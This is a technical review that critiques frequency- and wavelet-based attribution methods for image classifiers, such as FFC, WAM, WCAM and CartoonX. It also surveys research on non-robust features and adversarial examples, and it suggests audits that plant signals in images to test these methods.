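Liu and colleagues test FFC with a combined deletion score. They remove the top-ranked features first and then, in a second run, the lowest-ranked features first. The score is the area between the two curves of the model's confidence, so higher is better. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Ranking | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| FFC | 6.59 | 6.76 |
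| Energy of each wave, without using the model | 6.34 | 6.26 |
| Frequency of each wave, without using the model | 2.79 | 2.37 |
| Integrated Gradients on pixels | 2.62 | 1.95 |
| Transform of the finished Integrated Gradients map | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Grad-CAM on pixels | 2.13 | 0.04 |
| Transform of the finished Grad-CAM map | 3.23 | 3.35 |

For ResNet-18, FFC beats Integrated Gradients on pixels by 3.97 points. The energy ranking, which does not use the model, beats Integrated Gradients by 3.72 points, or about 94 percent of FFC's advantage. For VGG16 the figure is 90 percent. These results are better read as showing that the gradient adds a little to a ranking that already does well for other reasons. Liu and colleagues instead conclude from FFC's remaining lead that energy does not explain their results.

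The Grad-CAM rows support the same conclusion. Grad-CAM's coarse heatmap contains no information about fast waves, yet its transform scores higher than Integrated Gradients on pixels. The heatmap is smooth, so most of its power is at low frequencies and its transform ranks slow waves first. Those are also the strongest waves in most photographs.

The table lacks the most natural baseline, gradient times input computed correctly for each coefficient. Liu and colleagues compare FFC with transforms of finished heatmaps, and outperforming those doesn't show that FFC's extra steps are necessary.

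Keeping 4 percent of the coefficients preserved 80 percent of a Vision Transformer's decisions on ImageNet, while ResNet-50 needed 15 percent. A decision counts as preserved if the model's top class stays the same, whether or not it is correct. With the ranking from *Fourier Feature Attribution* instead, the transformer needed 8 percent, so these figures depend on the ranking and are only upper limits on what the model needs. Four percent of a 224 × 224 spectrum is about 2,000 coefficients, as many as a low-pass filter with a radius of 25 cycles keeps. That filter would leave a picture about as sharp as a thumbnail 50 pixels wide. The 4 percent figure would be evidence of unusual reliance on frequency patterns only if ranking coefficients by energy required many more of them to preserve as many decisions.

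The correct answers are known in the artificial dataset because each class has its own signal, to which the researchers added random noise before training a small network. FFC identified the signals exactly in more than 90 percent of cases when the noise had a variance of 5 and the signal values ranged from −1.8 to 1.8. A Fourier transform makes a wave stand out from such noise by adding up its contribution across the whole recording. A single wave of height 1.8 and 1,000 points long, for example, would have a coefficient of size 900, compared with about 71 for a typical noise coefficient, so the energy ranking would find it too. Because the dataset has no decoys of equal strength, the test can't show whether FFC finds the wave a model uses or just the strongest wave in the data.

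In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took misclassified images and removed between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 of the coefficients, starting with those FFC ranked highest. This corrected 25 to 28 percent of the errors, compared with 3 percent for random removal. Removing the highest-energy coefficients worked about as often as using FFC's ranking, so the correction rate gives no reason to prefer FFC. In one case, removing 15 coefficients corrected a transformer that had mistaken a kite for a bustard. Transformed back into an image, the removed coefficients showed a yellowish background like those common in bustard photographs, which is a plausible explanation for the mistake.

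They also copied top-ranked coefficients from one class into CIFAR-10 images of another. For four target classes, swapping 1 percent of the coefficients changed the prediction to the new class nearly 80 percent of the time, so the copied coefficients can determine the output. On a 32 × 32 image, however, 1 percent is only about ten coefficients per channel, and if those are the lowest frequencies, the swap replaces the general layout of light and color. Repeating the test with the ten strongest coefficients would show how much the ranking matters.

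FFC's clearest advantage is speed. On a ResNet-50, one FFC step took 0.071 seconds for 128 images, while Integrated Gradients took 1.422 seconds for 16 images. FFC was therefore about 160 times faster per image. The score $R_k$ also needs only one backward pass, so it should be about equally fast.

### Whether zero power means "absent"

Researchers give two arguments that frequencies are easier to remove cleanly than pixels. *Fourier Feature Attribution* treats blackening a pixel as adding a pulse to the image. Chen and colleagues reason that because a convolution is linear in the frequency components, each component's reference value should be zero.

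If linearity justified zero as the reference for waves, it would equally justify black as the reference for pixels. An image is a sum of waves, but it is also a sum of single-pixel images, and setting a pixel to zero removes one term from the second sum. A convolution is linear in both the waves and the pixels.

The practical argument is better. Removing one weak wave changes every pixel slightly and leaves no hard edge, whereas blacking out a pixel in a bright sky leaves a conspicuous dot. This advantage shrinks as the test removes more waves, because ripples appear and clipping can put power back into the removed frequencies.

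Zero power can also be evidence for a class. Some of the networks that Adebayo and colleagues trained, for example, recognize one class by its blurred backgrounds. Deleting the high frequencies from a sharp photograph blurs it, which adds the cue that such a model relies on. For these models, a more neutral method is to replace each coefficient with that of the same wave in a randomly chosen photograph, and to average the results over many such photographs. The spectrum then looks ordinary, although the phases no longer fit the rest of the picture.

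### Comparing pixel deletion with frequency deletion

Liu and colleagues remove equal numbers of pixels and coefficients to make the comparison fair, but the two removals do very different amounts of damage. In the idealized photograph from earlier sections, the slowest 10 percent of the waves contain about 78 percent of the power, excluding the average. Removing them leaves mostly edges and grain, while removing a random 10 percent of the pixels leaves the picture easy to recognize. In the second run, removing pixels does more damage. Removing 90 percent of them leaves scattered dots, while removing the fastest 90 percent of the waves blurs the photograph.

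Both runs therefore raise the combined score of any frequency ranking that puts strong waves first. The scores of 6.59 for FFC and 2.62 for Integrated Gradients on pixels do not show that one method explains the model better.

Comparisons within the frequency domain are sounder, provided the test removes conjugate pairs of coefficients together and keeps the average brightness unchanged. Plotting the model's confidence against the power removed, rather than the number of coefficients removed, reduces the advantage of strong waves. A ranking then does well if it finds waves whose removal changes the confidence a lot relative to their power.

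Even within one domain, a very good insertion or deletion curve can be suspicious. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* reports both tests on a sleep classifier with 80 percent accuracy. With the ranking from *FreqRISE*, the average probability of the true class quickly reached 0.95 in the insertion test, and in the deletion test it fell below the 20 percent expected from guessing. *FreqRISE* had found frequencies that push the model toward or away from a given answer, which is different from finding why the model gave its original answer.

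### Checks on a frequency map

The simplest check is to rank the coefficients by $|X_k|$ and run the same deletion test. If the resulting curve is nearly the same as the attribution's, the attribution reveals little beyond the image's own spectrum. A stricter check is to shuffle the attribution scores among coefficients of similar frequency and amplitude, then repeat the test. If the attribution identifies particular waves, the shuffled scores should do clearly worse.

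Next, the auditor recomputes the map with an untrained copy of the network. Both $R_k$ and FFC contain the image's amplitudes, so the new map will inevitably resemble the original somewhat. Comparing only the sensitivities, $\mathrm{Re}(\overline{G_k}X_k)/|X_k|$, removes most of this resemblance. Peaks that remain at multiples of 7 cycles probably come from striding. If an FFC map hardly changes, its amplitude term is dominating the score, and the step size is too small for that image.

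The most direct test uses the planted waves and decoys described earlier, and checks whether the six planted coefficients rank above the six decoys of equal strength. This ranking is easier to interpret than the share of FFC scores on the planted coefficients, because FFC scores can be negative and include every wave's amplitude. Amplitude cannot separate the planted coefficients from the decoys. The coefficients come in three pairs of each kind, so a random ranking would put all six planted coefficients first only one time in 20. Twenty marked images that contain the decoys are enough to distinguish a working method from chance.

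If a network measures the power of a wave, even the gradient does not reveal this on an unmarked image, because $G_k$ is proportional to $X_k$ and the wave is missing. The auditor can instead add a faint copy of the wave to the image and compute the gradient there. If the network does measure power, doubling the strength of the added wave should double $G_k$ and quadruple $R_k$.

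## Recover where the pattern is as well as how fine it is

A Fourier map shows how fine a pattern is but not where it is, because every coefficient describes a wave that covers the whole image. If a model relies on the texture of an animal's fur, the map can't separate that texture from equally fine grass in the background. The coefficients still encode the positions, but only through how thousands of waves line up.

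When the 28-cycle wave from the earlier detector fills a 224 × 224 image, one conjugate pair of coefficients holds all of its power. If the wave appears only in one 32 × 32-pixel patch, that pair holds 2 percent of its power, and the rest spreads over more than 37,000 other coefficients.

This is a trade-off between precision in place and precision in frequency. Take an image $M$ pixels wide and a pattern much smaller than the image. Let $\Delta x$ be the standard deviation of the pattern's power in pixels, and $\Delta r$ the standard deviation of its frequency in cycles per image. Then

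$$\Delta x\,\Delta r\ \ge\ \frac{M}{4\pi},$$

which is about 18 for a 224-pixel image. A texture with $\Delta x=8$ pixels therefore has a frequency spread of at least 2.2 cycles. A wavelet transform accepts a different compromise at each scale. Its fine wavelets have a precise position and a broad range of frequencies, and its coarse wavelets have the reverse.

### A two-level example

The simplest wavelet is the Haar wavelet. It replaces each block of 2 × 2 pixels, with $a,b$ above $c,d$, by four coefficients:

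$$A=\tfrac{a+b+c+d}{2},\quad V=\tfrac{a-b+c-d}{2},\quad H=\tfrac{a+b-c-d}{2},\quad D=\tfrac{a-b-c+d}{2}.$$

$A$ is twice the block's average. $V$ responds to vertical edges and stripes, $H$ to horizontal ones and $D$ to diagonal patterns. For the second level, the transform applies the same formulas to the grid of $A$ values. Consider a 4 × 4 image with faint stripes in one corner and a brighter right half:

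| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 104 | 96 | 120 | 120 |
| Row 1 | 104 | 96 | 120 | 120 |
| Row 2 | 100 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Row 3 | 100 | 100 | 120 | 120 |

At the first level, the only nonzero detail coefficient is $V=8$ in the upper left block, where the stripes are. The $A$ values are 200 on the left and 240 on the right in both rows. At the second level, these give $V=-40$ for the brighter right half and $A=440$ for the overall brightness. Three coefficients describe the whole image, compared with ten for a Fourier transform.

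The example is unusually simple because the edges line up with the blocks. If the image shifts one pixel to the right, with the last column wrapping around to the front, it needs seven coefficients and the −40 disappears. The same shift would not change the Fourier amplitudes. An auditor should therefore recompute a wavelet map for a few shifted copies of the image before trusting any single coefficient.

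On a 224 × 224 image, the first three levels cover these ranges:

| Level | Size of the detail | Cycles per image | Coefficients per orientation | Share of the 28-cycle wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 pixels | 56–112 | 112 × 112 | 14.6% |
| 2 | 2–4 pixels | 28–56 | 56 × 56 | 72.9% |
| 3 | 4–8 pixels | 14–28 | 28 × 28 | 12.5% |

The last column is for the Haar wavelet, which separates neighboring frequency ranges poorly. When the wave fills the image, representing it takes 16,464 Haar coefficients, compared with two Fourier coefficients. When the wave is confined to one 32 × 32 patch, it takes 336 Haar coefficients, all at that patch's location.

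### The Wavelet Attribution Method

The Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM) of Kasmi and colleagues scores wavelet coefficients using the model's gradient. If $B$ is the matrix that turns the coefficients $z$ into the image $x=Bz$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z}=B^{\mathsf T}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

For Haar and other orthonormal wavelets, $B^{\mathsf T}$ is the wavelet transform itself, so the result is the wavelet transform of the signed pixel gradient, and computing it takes one backward pass.

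Two smoother versions of the method apply SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients to the wavelet coefficients. The SmoothGrad version adds its noise to the pixels, and the Integrated Gradients version usually starts from a baseline where all coefficients are zero. As with pixels, the Integrated Gradients scores add up to the change in the model's output. Kasmi and colleagues say this holds only for smooth wavelets, which excludes Haar, but the restriction is unnecessary because $Bz$ is linear in the coefficients for any wavelet. They recommend the SmoothGrad version for finding important details within a scale and the Integrated Gradients version for comparing scales.

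They tested both on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. The table shows averages over the networks. Faithfulness is again insertion minus deletion, and μ-Fidelity is the correlation between the total importance of a group of features and the drop in the model's probability when the test removes that group:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Faithfulness | μ-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
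| WAM, SmoothGrad version | 0.539 | 0.153 | 0.386 | 0.213 |
| WAM, Integrated Gradients version | 0.473 | 0.099 | 0.373 | 0.171 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.299 | 0.107 | 0.164 |
| SmoothGrad on pixels | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.009 | 0.222 |
| Integrated Gradients on pixels | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.228 |

The large gain in faithfulness is weak evidence that WAM explains these models better, as was Fast Fourier Correlation's lead over pixel methods. WAM's faithfulness test removes wavelet coefficients instead of pixels, and a small share of the coefficients can hold most of an image's power. In the idealized photograph from earlier sections, the coarsest 784 coefficients, 1.6 percent of the total, hold about 60 percent of the power, excluding the average. The comparison doesn't include a ranking by coefficient size alone, so it can't show whether WAM does better than simply choosing the largest coefficients.

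On μ-Fidelity, both wavelet versions score lower than both pixel versions. The pixel scores depend heavily on the test. Integrated Gradients had a faithfulness of 0.000 on a ResNet in this test, while Muzellec and colleagues measured 0.24 on a larger ResNet.

In another of the paper's checks, the insertion and deletion scores for images were identical to eight decimal places for three kinds of wavelet. They should differ at least slightly, because different wavelets give different coefficients to rank and remove. Kasmi and colleagues take the match as evidence that the choice of wavelet doesn't matter, but the test software may have used the same wavelet each time.

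On photographs from PASCAL VOC, WAM's most important point was on the right object about 60 percent of the time for a ResNet, compared with 48 percent for Grad-CAM. Summing WAM's scores at each scale also showed that an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than three networks trained to resist adversarial attacks did, which matches a known result.

These sums need a baseline. Three quarters of all wavelet coefficients are at the finest scale, so evidence spread evenly over the coefficients would give that scale 75 percent of the total. A detector for the fixed pattern of random plus and minus signs would produce this profile, which an auditor could easily mistake for reliance on high frequencies, although the pattern has power at every frequency. Running the method on a randomized network gives a second baseline. Kasmi and colleagues found that randomizing the weights changed the Integrated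 Gradients version less than the SmoothGrad version, because coarse scales are more important even in random networks.

### Masking wavelet regions without gradients

*Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier method that needs only the model's output, the Wavelet Scale Attribution Method (WCAM). It lays a 28 × 28 grid over the image's wavelet transform, and each of the 784 regions contains 64 coefficients with a similar scale, orientation and position. It then weakens the regions by random amounts, transforms the coefficients back into an image and runs the model on it.

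To score region $k$, the method compares a randomly masked image $A_j$ with a copy $C_j^{(k)}$ in which only the mask value of region $k$ is different. If $\hat V$ is the variance of the model's output over all masked images, the score is

$$T_k=\frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(S(A_j)-S(C_j^{(k)})\big)^2 .$$

This estimates the total Sobol index, the share of the output's variation that involves region $k$, alone or together with other regions. The index therefore captures interactions that removing regions one at a time misses. But it is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a region counts for or against the class.

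The default of $N=8$ requires 8 × 786 = 6,288 runs of the model per image. Kasmi and colleagues chose it partly by looking at maps for different values of $N$. But an average of eight squared differences is imprecise. If the differences follow a bell curve, the standard error of the average is half the true value, so small differences in a region's rank mean little.

On 100 ImageNet photographs, WCAM had a μ-Fidelity of 0.191 for ResNet50, compared with 0.112 for Integrated Gradients. For MobileNet, WCAM scored 0.105, while the best method scored 0.279. When the researchers added up the scales to get an ordinary pixel map, the ResNet50 score dropped to −0.037. They conclude that the advantage comes from working with scales, and that the coarse scales were essential. The results also fit the simpler explanation that removing coarse coefficients damages the image most.

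Their measurements are also a reason not to summarize a class with a single scale profile. Across 20 ImageNet classes, the scales the model relied on differed about as much between two images of the same class as between two random images.

For the whole-image wave, WCAM would have much the same problem as occlusion. At the second level, the vertical details fill 49 of the 784 regions, each covering 32 × 32 pixels, so removing one changes the score only slightly. Masking the entire level would be a better test.

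### Rooftop solar panels, where scales are distances

In aerial photographs, each wavelet scale corresponds to a size on the ground. At 20 centimeters per pixel, the finest level contains details of 20 to 40 centimeters, and the third contains details of 0.8 to 1.6 meters. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2024) uses this to investigate a ResNet-50 that detects rooftop solar panels.

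They trained the network on Google images and tested it on other images, including photographs of the same roofs from the French mapping agency IGN. The F1 score combines the share of panels found with the share of detections that are correct:

| Test images | F1 score | Panels found |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 20 cm per pixel, as in training | 0.98 | 99% |
| Google, locations outside France | 0.98 | 99% |
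| Google, 10 cm per pixel | 0.89 | 81% |
| IGN, 20 cm per pixel | 0.46 | 32% |

The roofs and the resolution were the same in the first and last rows, so the network must have depended on something about how the pictures were taken. Grad-CAM highlighted the panels that the network found, but when the network missed a panel, Grad-CAM highlighted no particular region and so did not explain the miss.

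The wavelet maps suggested an explanation for some roofs. On one, the network had relied on the panel's grid pattern, which was clearest at the 4–8 pixel scale and missing from the IGN image. On another, described in the WAM paper, the important coefficients included background noise at the finest scale. Kasmi and colleagues suggest that the network missed the panel in the other image because that image was cleaner. An auditor could test this by adding similar noise to the clean image and checking whether the network then finds the panel.

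There is little evidence beyond selected examples. Kasmi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 between how much WCAM's scale profile changed between providers and how much the predicted probability changed. With a p-value of 0.19, this could easily be due to chance. These figures imply a sample of only about 55 roofs. The similarity of the two photographs' coarse structure, measured without any attribution, had a clearer correlation with the change in probability, at −0.41.

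A network trained on IGN images had an F1 score of 0.91 on Google images, so the failure occurred mainly when networks trained on Google images were tested on IGN images. The researchers attribute this to fine detail that is present only in the Google images. When they blurred the Google images during training, the network found 98 percent of the panels in IGN images, while a comparable network trained without blur found 30 percent. However, it also reported panels in 51 percent of the images that had none, up from 4 percent. Blurring changed what the network responded to, but it did not produce a reliable detector.

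### Sparse masks and the artifacts they create

CartoonX, from Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, searches for a small set of wavelet coefficients that preserves the model's output. It gives each coefficient a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimize

$$\text{average change in the output}+\lambda\sum_i m_i .$$

The method replaces whatever the mask removes with random noise that has a similar mean and spread at each scale. The result is a simplified picture rather than a heatmap. It keeps sharp detail only where the model's output seems to depend on it, because fine detail takes many coefficients. In one example, a network had labeled a man in a striped sweater "screw", and the simplified picture made the stripes look like a screw's thread.

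This preference for few coefficients penalizes a pattern that covers the whole image. Vertical stripes with 84 cycles are mostly at the finest level, where they can involve a quarter of all coefficients. At the lowest penalty Kolek and colleagues used, keeping a quarter of the mask adds 5 to the objective. Losing the prediction completely adds at most 1, if the change in the output is measured as the squared change in probability. The best mask would therefore discard the stripes, even if the model used nothing else.

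*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) replaces wavelets with shearlets, which are elongated and come in more directions, so they represent edges more efficiently. The resulting method, ShearletX, also penalizes the total brightness left in the picture. This removes the blurry areas that CartoonX leaves, but it makes a faint pattern covering the whole image even less likely to survive. WaveletX is CartoonX with the same penalty added.

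A mask can also create evidence that was never in the photograph. For a picture of a barn, an unrestricted pixel mask drew an artificial barn out of its own edges. The researchers measure this with a hallucination score:

$$\mathrm{HS}=\frac{\text{edge pixels in the explanation but not in the image}}{\text{edge pixels in the image}} .$$

On 500 ImageNet photographs, unrestricted pixel masks scored extremely high and very smooth pixel masks scored close to zero. ShearletX and WaveletX scored only moderately higher than the smooth masks. The study did not score the original CartoonX.

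The researchers also prove that masking wavelet or shearlet coefficients cannot create new edges in a continuous image. The proof depends on how the coefficients behave at ever finer scales, but a digital image has no detail finer than a pixel. In a row of pixels with values 100, 110, 120 and 130, removing the finest Haar coefficients leaves 105, 105, 125 and 125. This creates a step of 20 in the middle, twice as large as any in the original. Kolek and colleagues had noticed the same effect in CartoonX, where Haar wavelets produced pictures made of large squares.

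A more serious limitation for an audit of imperceptible patterns is that the hallucination score counts edges, so it could miss a faint ripple that the mask introduced and that the model responds to. As with a dominant frequency map, the auditor should apply the same mask to photographs of other classes and check whether the model still predicts the original class.

### Choosing a basis, and testing the choice

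The right basis depends on what the auditor suspects:

| Suspected evidence | Best basis | Appearance in a wavelet map |
|---|---|---|
| Regular pattern over the whole image | Fourier | One or two scales active everywhere |
| Texture in one area | Wavelets | A few scales active in that area |
| Long edges or contours | Shearlets | Many small pieces along the edge |
| Fixed random pattern | None of these | Importance at every scale and position |

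In the first case, a wavelet map still shows that the pattern is everywhere and roughly how fine it is, but it can't identify the frequency because one level covers a whole octave. In the last case, the auditor has to look for the pattern itself in the training data.

The papers on WAM, WCAM, CartoonX and ShearletX evaluate their methods with examples and with deletion, insertion and similar scores. None of them tests whether a method can find a planted signal that covers the whole image. The closest experiment is in the WAM paper, where the researchers added white noise to a recording of a crow, but the noise was a distraction rather than a cue for the model to use. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which combines Haar wavelets with a search that refines selected regions of very large images, evaluates localization, fidelity and the computation required. Such a search may have little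 to guide it when the evidence is equally weak in every region.

*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) tested whether attribution methods could recover a frequency planted in simulated data. The label depended on whether one randomly chosen frequency was stronger than its median. Across 500 simulated datasets, Integrated Gradients failed to rank that frequency first in 4.2 percent of cases, and contextual decomposition failed in 0.4 percent. The data were random numbers rather than images, and the test used no wavelets.

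An auditor can test a wavelet map by adapting the earlier recipe for planted waves. The recipe's three signal waves have 31 to 35 cycles, so most of their power should be at the second wavelet level. The auditor would train one network on waves that fill the image, and another on the same waves inside a single patch whose position changes from image to image. A good wavelet map would highlight the second level across the whole image for the first network and only inside the patch for the other. The second level contains 19 percent of all coefficients, so a random map would put about 19 percent of its importance there. The decoy waves should be at a different level, because wavelets can't reliably separate two waves within the same octave.

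## Test for predictive features that people cannot see

Fourier and wavelet maps do not reveal a pattern with some power at every frequency and position, such as the fixed pattern of random plus and minus signs. An auditor can look for one without choosing a basis, by checking whether tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image reverse the model's evidence. Ilyas and colleagues formally defined this idea, and their experiments are still the main evidence that ordinary photographs contain predictive features that people cannot see.

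### Useful, robustly useful and non-robust features

Take two classes and give each image $x$ a label $y$ of 1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. Let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over the dataset and $\Delta$ for the set of changes that an adversary may make. Then

$$\text{usefulness}=\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big],\qquad \text{robust usefulness}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

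A feature is useful if its usefulness is clearly above zero, and robustly useful if its robust usefulness is also above zero. A non-robust feature is useful but has negative robust usefulness.

For the eight-pixel rows whose classes differ only in the sign of the fast wave, the feature $f=F(4)/16$ has a usefulness of 1. An adversary who can change each pixel by up to 3 gray levels can lower $F(4)$ from 16 to −8, so the feature's robust usefulness is −8/16 = −0.5. With a limit of 1 gray level, its robust usefulness would be 8/16 = 0.5, and the feature would count as robust.

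Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a general formula for linear features. Let $f(x)=a\cdot x/s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of $a\cdot x$ over the dataset, and let the adversary move the image by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Then

$$\text{robust usefulness}=\text{usefulness}-\varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{s}.$$

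A feature is therefore fragile if the images vary little in its direction, even if it predicts the label very well.

### Training on one kind of feature at a time

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups many ImageNet classes into nine, such as dog, bird and insect. Their method requires a network that relies mostly on robust features. Adversarial training produces one by altering each training image to fool the current version of the network and then training on the altered image.

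To make a "robustified" training set, the researchers rebuilt every image $x$ as follows:

1. They started from a random training image, whose content has nothing to do with the class of $x$.
2. They changed its pixels by gradient descent until the last internal layer of the adversarially trained network responded almost as it does to $x$.
3. They gave the result the label of $x$.

The new image keeps what the robust network measures in $x$, while the rest comes from an unrelated picture and does not predict the label. For comparison, the researchers also made a "non-robust" set by using an ordinary network in step 2. These images look more like the random starting image than like $x$. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on the CIFAR-10 test set:

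| Training | Normal images | Attack, $\varepsilon=0.25$ | Attack, $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so $\varepsilon=0.5$ allows a typical change of about 2.3 gray levels per color value. A network trained in the ordinary way on the robustified images had some resistance to attack, so the weakness of ordinary networks comes at least partly from the data. The paper shows this experiment's accuracies for Restricted ImageNet only in a bar chart.

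In a second experiment, the training images looked mislabeled to people. The researchers picked a new class for each image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and used the new class as the label. A cat labeled "deer" still looked like a cat. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal images with their true labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
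|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Every class labeled as the next one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising because the visible objects in the training images were paired with the wrong labels. If the network had learned to label cat shapes "deer", it would have misclassified normal cats. On CIFAR-10, it gave the true label 43.7 percent of the time and the shifted label only 16.2 percent. As a control, the researchers created the small changes with an adversarially trained network. A network trained on those images gave the true label 5.8 percent of the time and the shifted label 65.5 percent, so it had learned mostly from the visible animals and objects.

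### Visible evidence inside the small changes

Robust features may explain part of the random-label result. A small change toward "frog" may make a picture slightly greener, and a network could learn from many such pictures that green means frog. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested for this leakage with a linear classifier that used only provably robust features. Trained on the random-label images, it classified 23.5 percent of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly. The right comparison is 63.3 percent, not the 88 percent Goh uses, which is the figure for Restricted ImageNet. With the shifted-label images, the same method scored 6.8 percent, which is below chance, so leakage does not explain the 43.7 percent.

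Goh also found a loophole in the formal definition. Averaging an obvious difference in brightness with a faint, irrelevant ripple gives a combined feature that is useful because of the brightness and non-robust because of the ripple, though neither part is both predictive and invisible. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, concede that the definition allows this but argue that their experiment excludes it. They reason that an attack would flip only the ripple, so a network trained on shifted labels would link the brightness to the wrong class and fail on normal images.

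A feature that satisfies the definition may still contain only what a person would notice, so the shifted-label experiment gives an auditor better evidence than the definition does.

### Adversarial examples that carry no feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed attacks that exploit the quirks of a single network. He changed each image so that the target network would give the wrong class while ten other networks, trained from different random weights, would still give the right one. He then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these images:

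| Attack on CIFAR-10 images | Fools the target | Fools a new network | Retrained network gives true label | Retrained network gives shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, up to 8 gray levels | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, up to 8 gray levels | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, $\varepsilon=2.5$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $\varepsilon=2.5$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

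Nakkiran's images fooled their target almost every time, but a network trained on them learned nothing useful for normal images. He also built a dataset of all-black and all-white pictures with slight pixel noise and 10 percent wrong labels. A robust classifier for these pictures exists, but changes of about one gray level could fool a ResNet18 that had memorized the wrong labels. The network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorized those labels.

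Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and pointed out that Nakkiran's results fit a trend they had found among five network designs. The better a design learned from the shifted-label images, the more often attacks made for the original network fooled it. This reply defends the claim that useful non-robust features exist. Their further claim that networks prefer these features to visible ones is less well supported, because in Nakkiran's replication with ordinary attacks limited to 8 gray levels, the network gave the shifted label more often than the true one.

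A successful attack on a model therefore doesn't show that the model relies on a hidden predictive pattern. The attack may have exploited such a pattern, or it may have exploited an error unrelated to how the model classifies normal images.

### Fragile parts of visible patterns

An invisible feature may be a small part of something visible, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than a separate trace such as sensor noise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested this by combining the two experiments. They trained networks on images that looked mislabeled, from which the networks should have learned only non-robust features. They then tested the networks on robustified images, in which only robust features should predict the class. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance.

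On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random labels correctly classified 21 to 23 percent of images robustified with adversarially trained networks. Leakage may explain part of that, since accuracy with shifted labels, which control for leakage, was only 11 to 14 percent, barely above the 10 percent expected by chance. The effect was clearer on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where accuracy with shifted labels was 22 to 24 percent and chance is about 11 percent. Springer and colleagues conclude that robust and non-robust features are entangled. But the robustification procedure removes non-robust features only approximately, so the images probably still contain some, which could also raise these scores.

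The result is compatible with the finding that ordinary networks learn predictive, fragile features, but it makes it less likely that all of these features are traces unrelated to the object. This makes heatmaps harder to interpret, because a map that correctly highlights a cat's face can't show whether the model relies on the face's shape or on fragile details within it.

### Features that only one kind of training finds

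Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a real feature should also help networks that learn without labels. They trained networks on robustified and non-robust images in four ways: ordinary training with labels, and label-free training to match different edited copies of an image, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then added a linear classifier to each network and divided its accuracy by that of a network trained the same way on the original images.

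In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.791 for robustified images and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust images was 0.645 when the network was trained with labels but only 0.074 when it learned to match copies. Attacks transferred well between different network designs trained with labels but poorly between networks trained in different ways.

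Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts of one kind of training and not truly useful. Whether the features count as real depends mostly on the definition. They still predict the labels of new images for networks trained with labels, and an auditor of such a classifier is looking for these shortcuts. The researchers also extracted non-robust features from the network that matched copies, which gave 60 percent accuracy with the same kind of training but 19 percent when training with labels. Hidden features found in one model may therefore be a poor guide to a model trained differently.

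### Many features sharing the same neurons

A newer explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features share neurons and their directions overlap. If 200 features each overlap with a "dog" feature by 0.1, activating each by 0.05 raises the dog reading by 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1. The arithmetic is the same as for the faint wave, with internal features in place of pixels. An attack can activate this many features in the right combination, which natural images rarely do.

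*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a small artificial network with known features. When the network had enough dimensions for every class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed its answer without also changing the true class. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features. The rate at which attacks transferred ranged from 5 percent between networks whose features were arranged differently to 98 percent between networks with nearly identical arrangements.

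Stevinson and colleagues also inserted a narrow layer into Vision Transformers and compared each attack's side effects on other classes with those predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional version classified only 59 percent of normal images correctly, compared with 89 percent for the ten-dimensional version, so the explanation fit the less accurate version better. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary.

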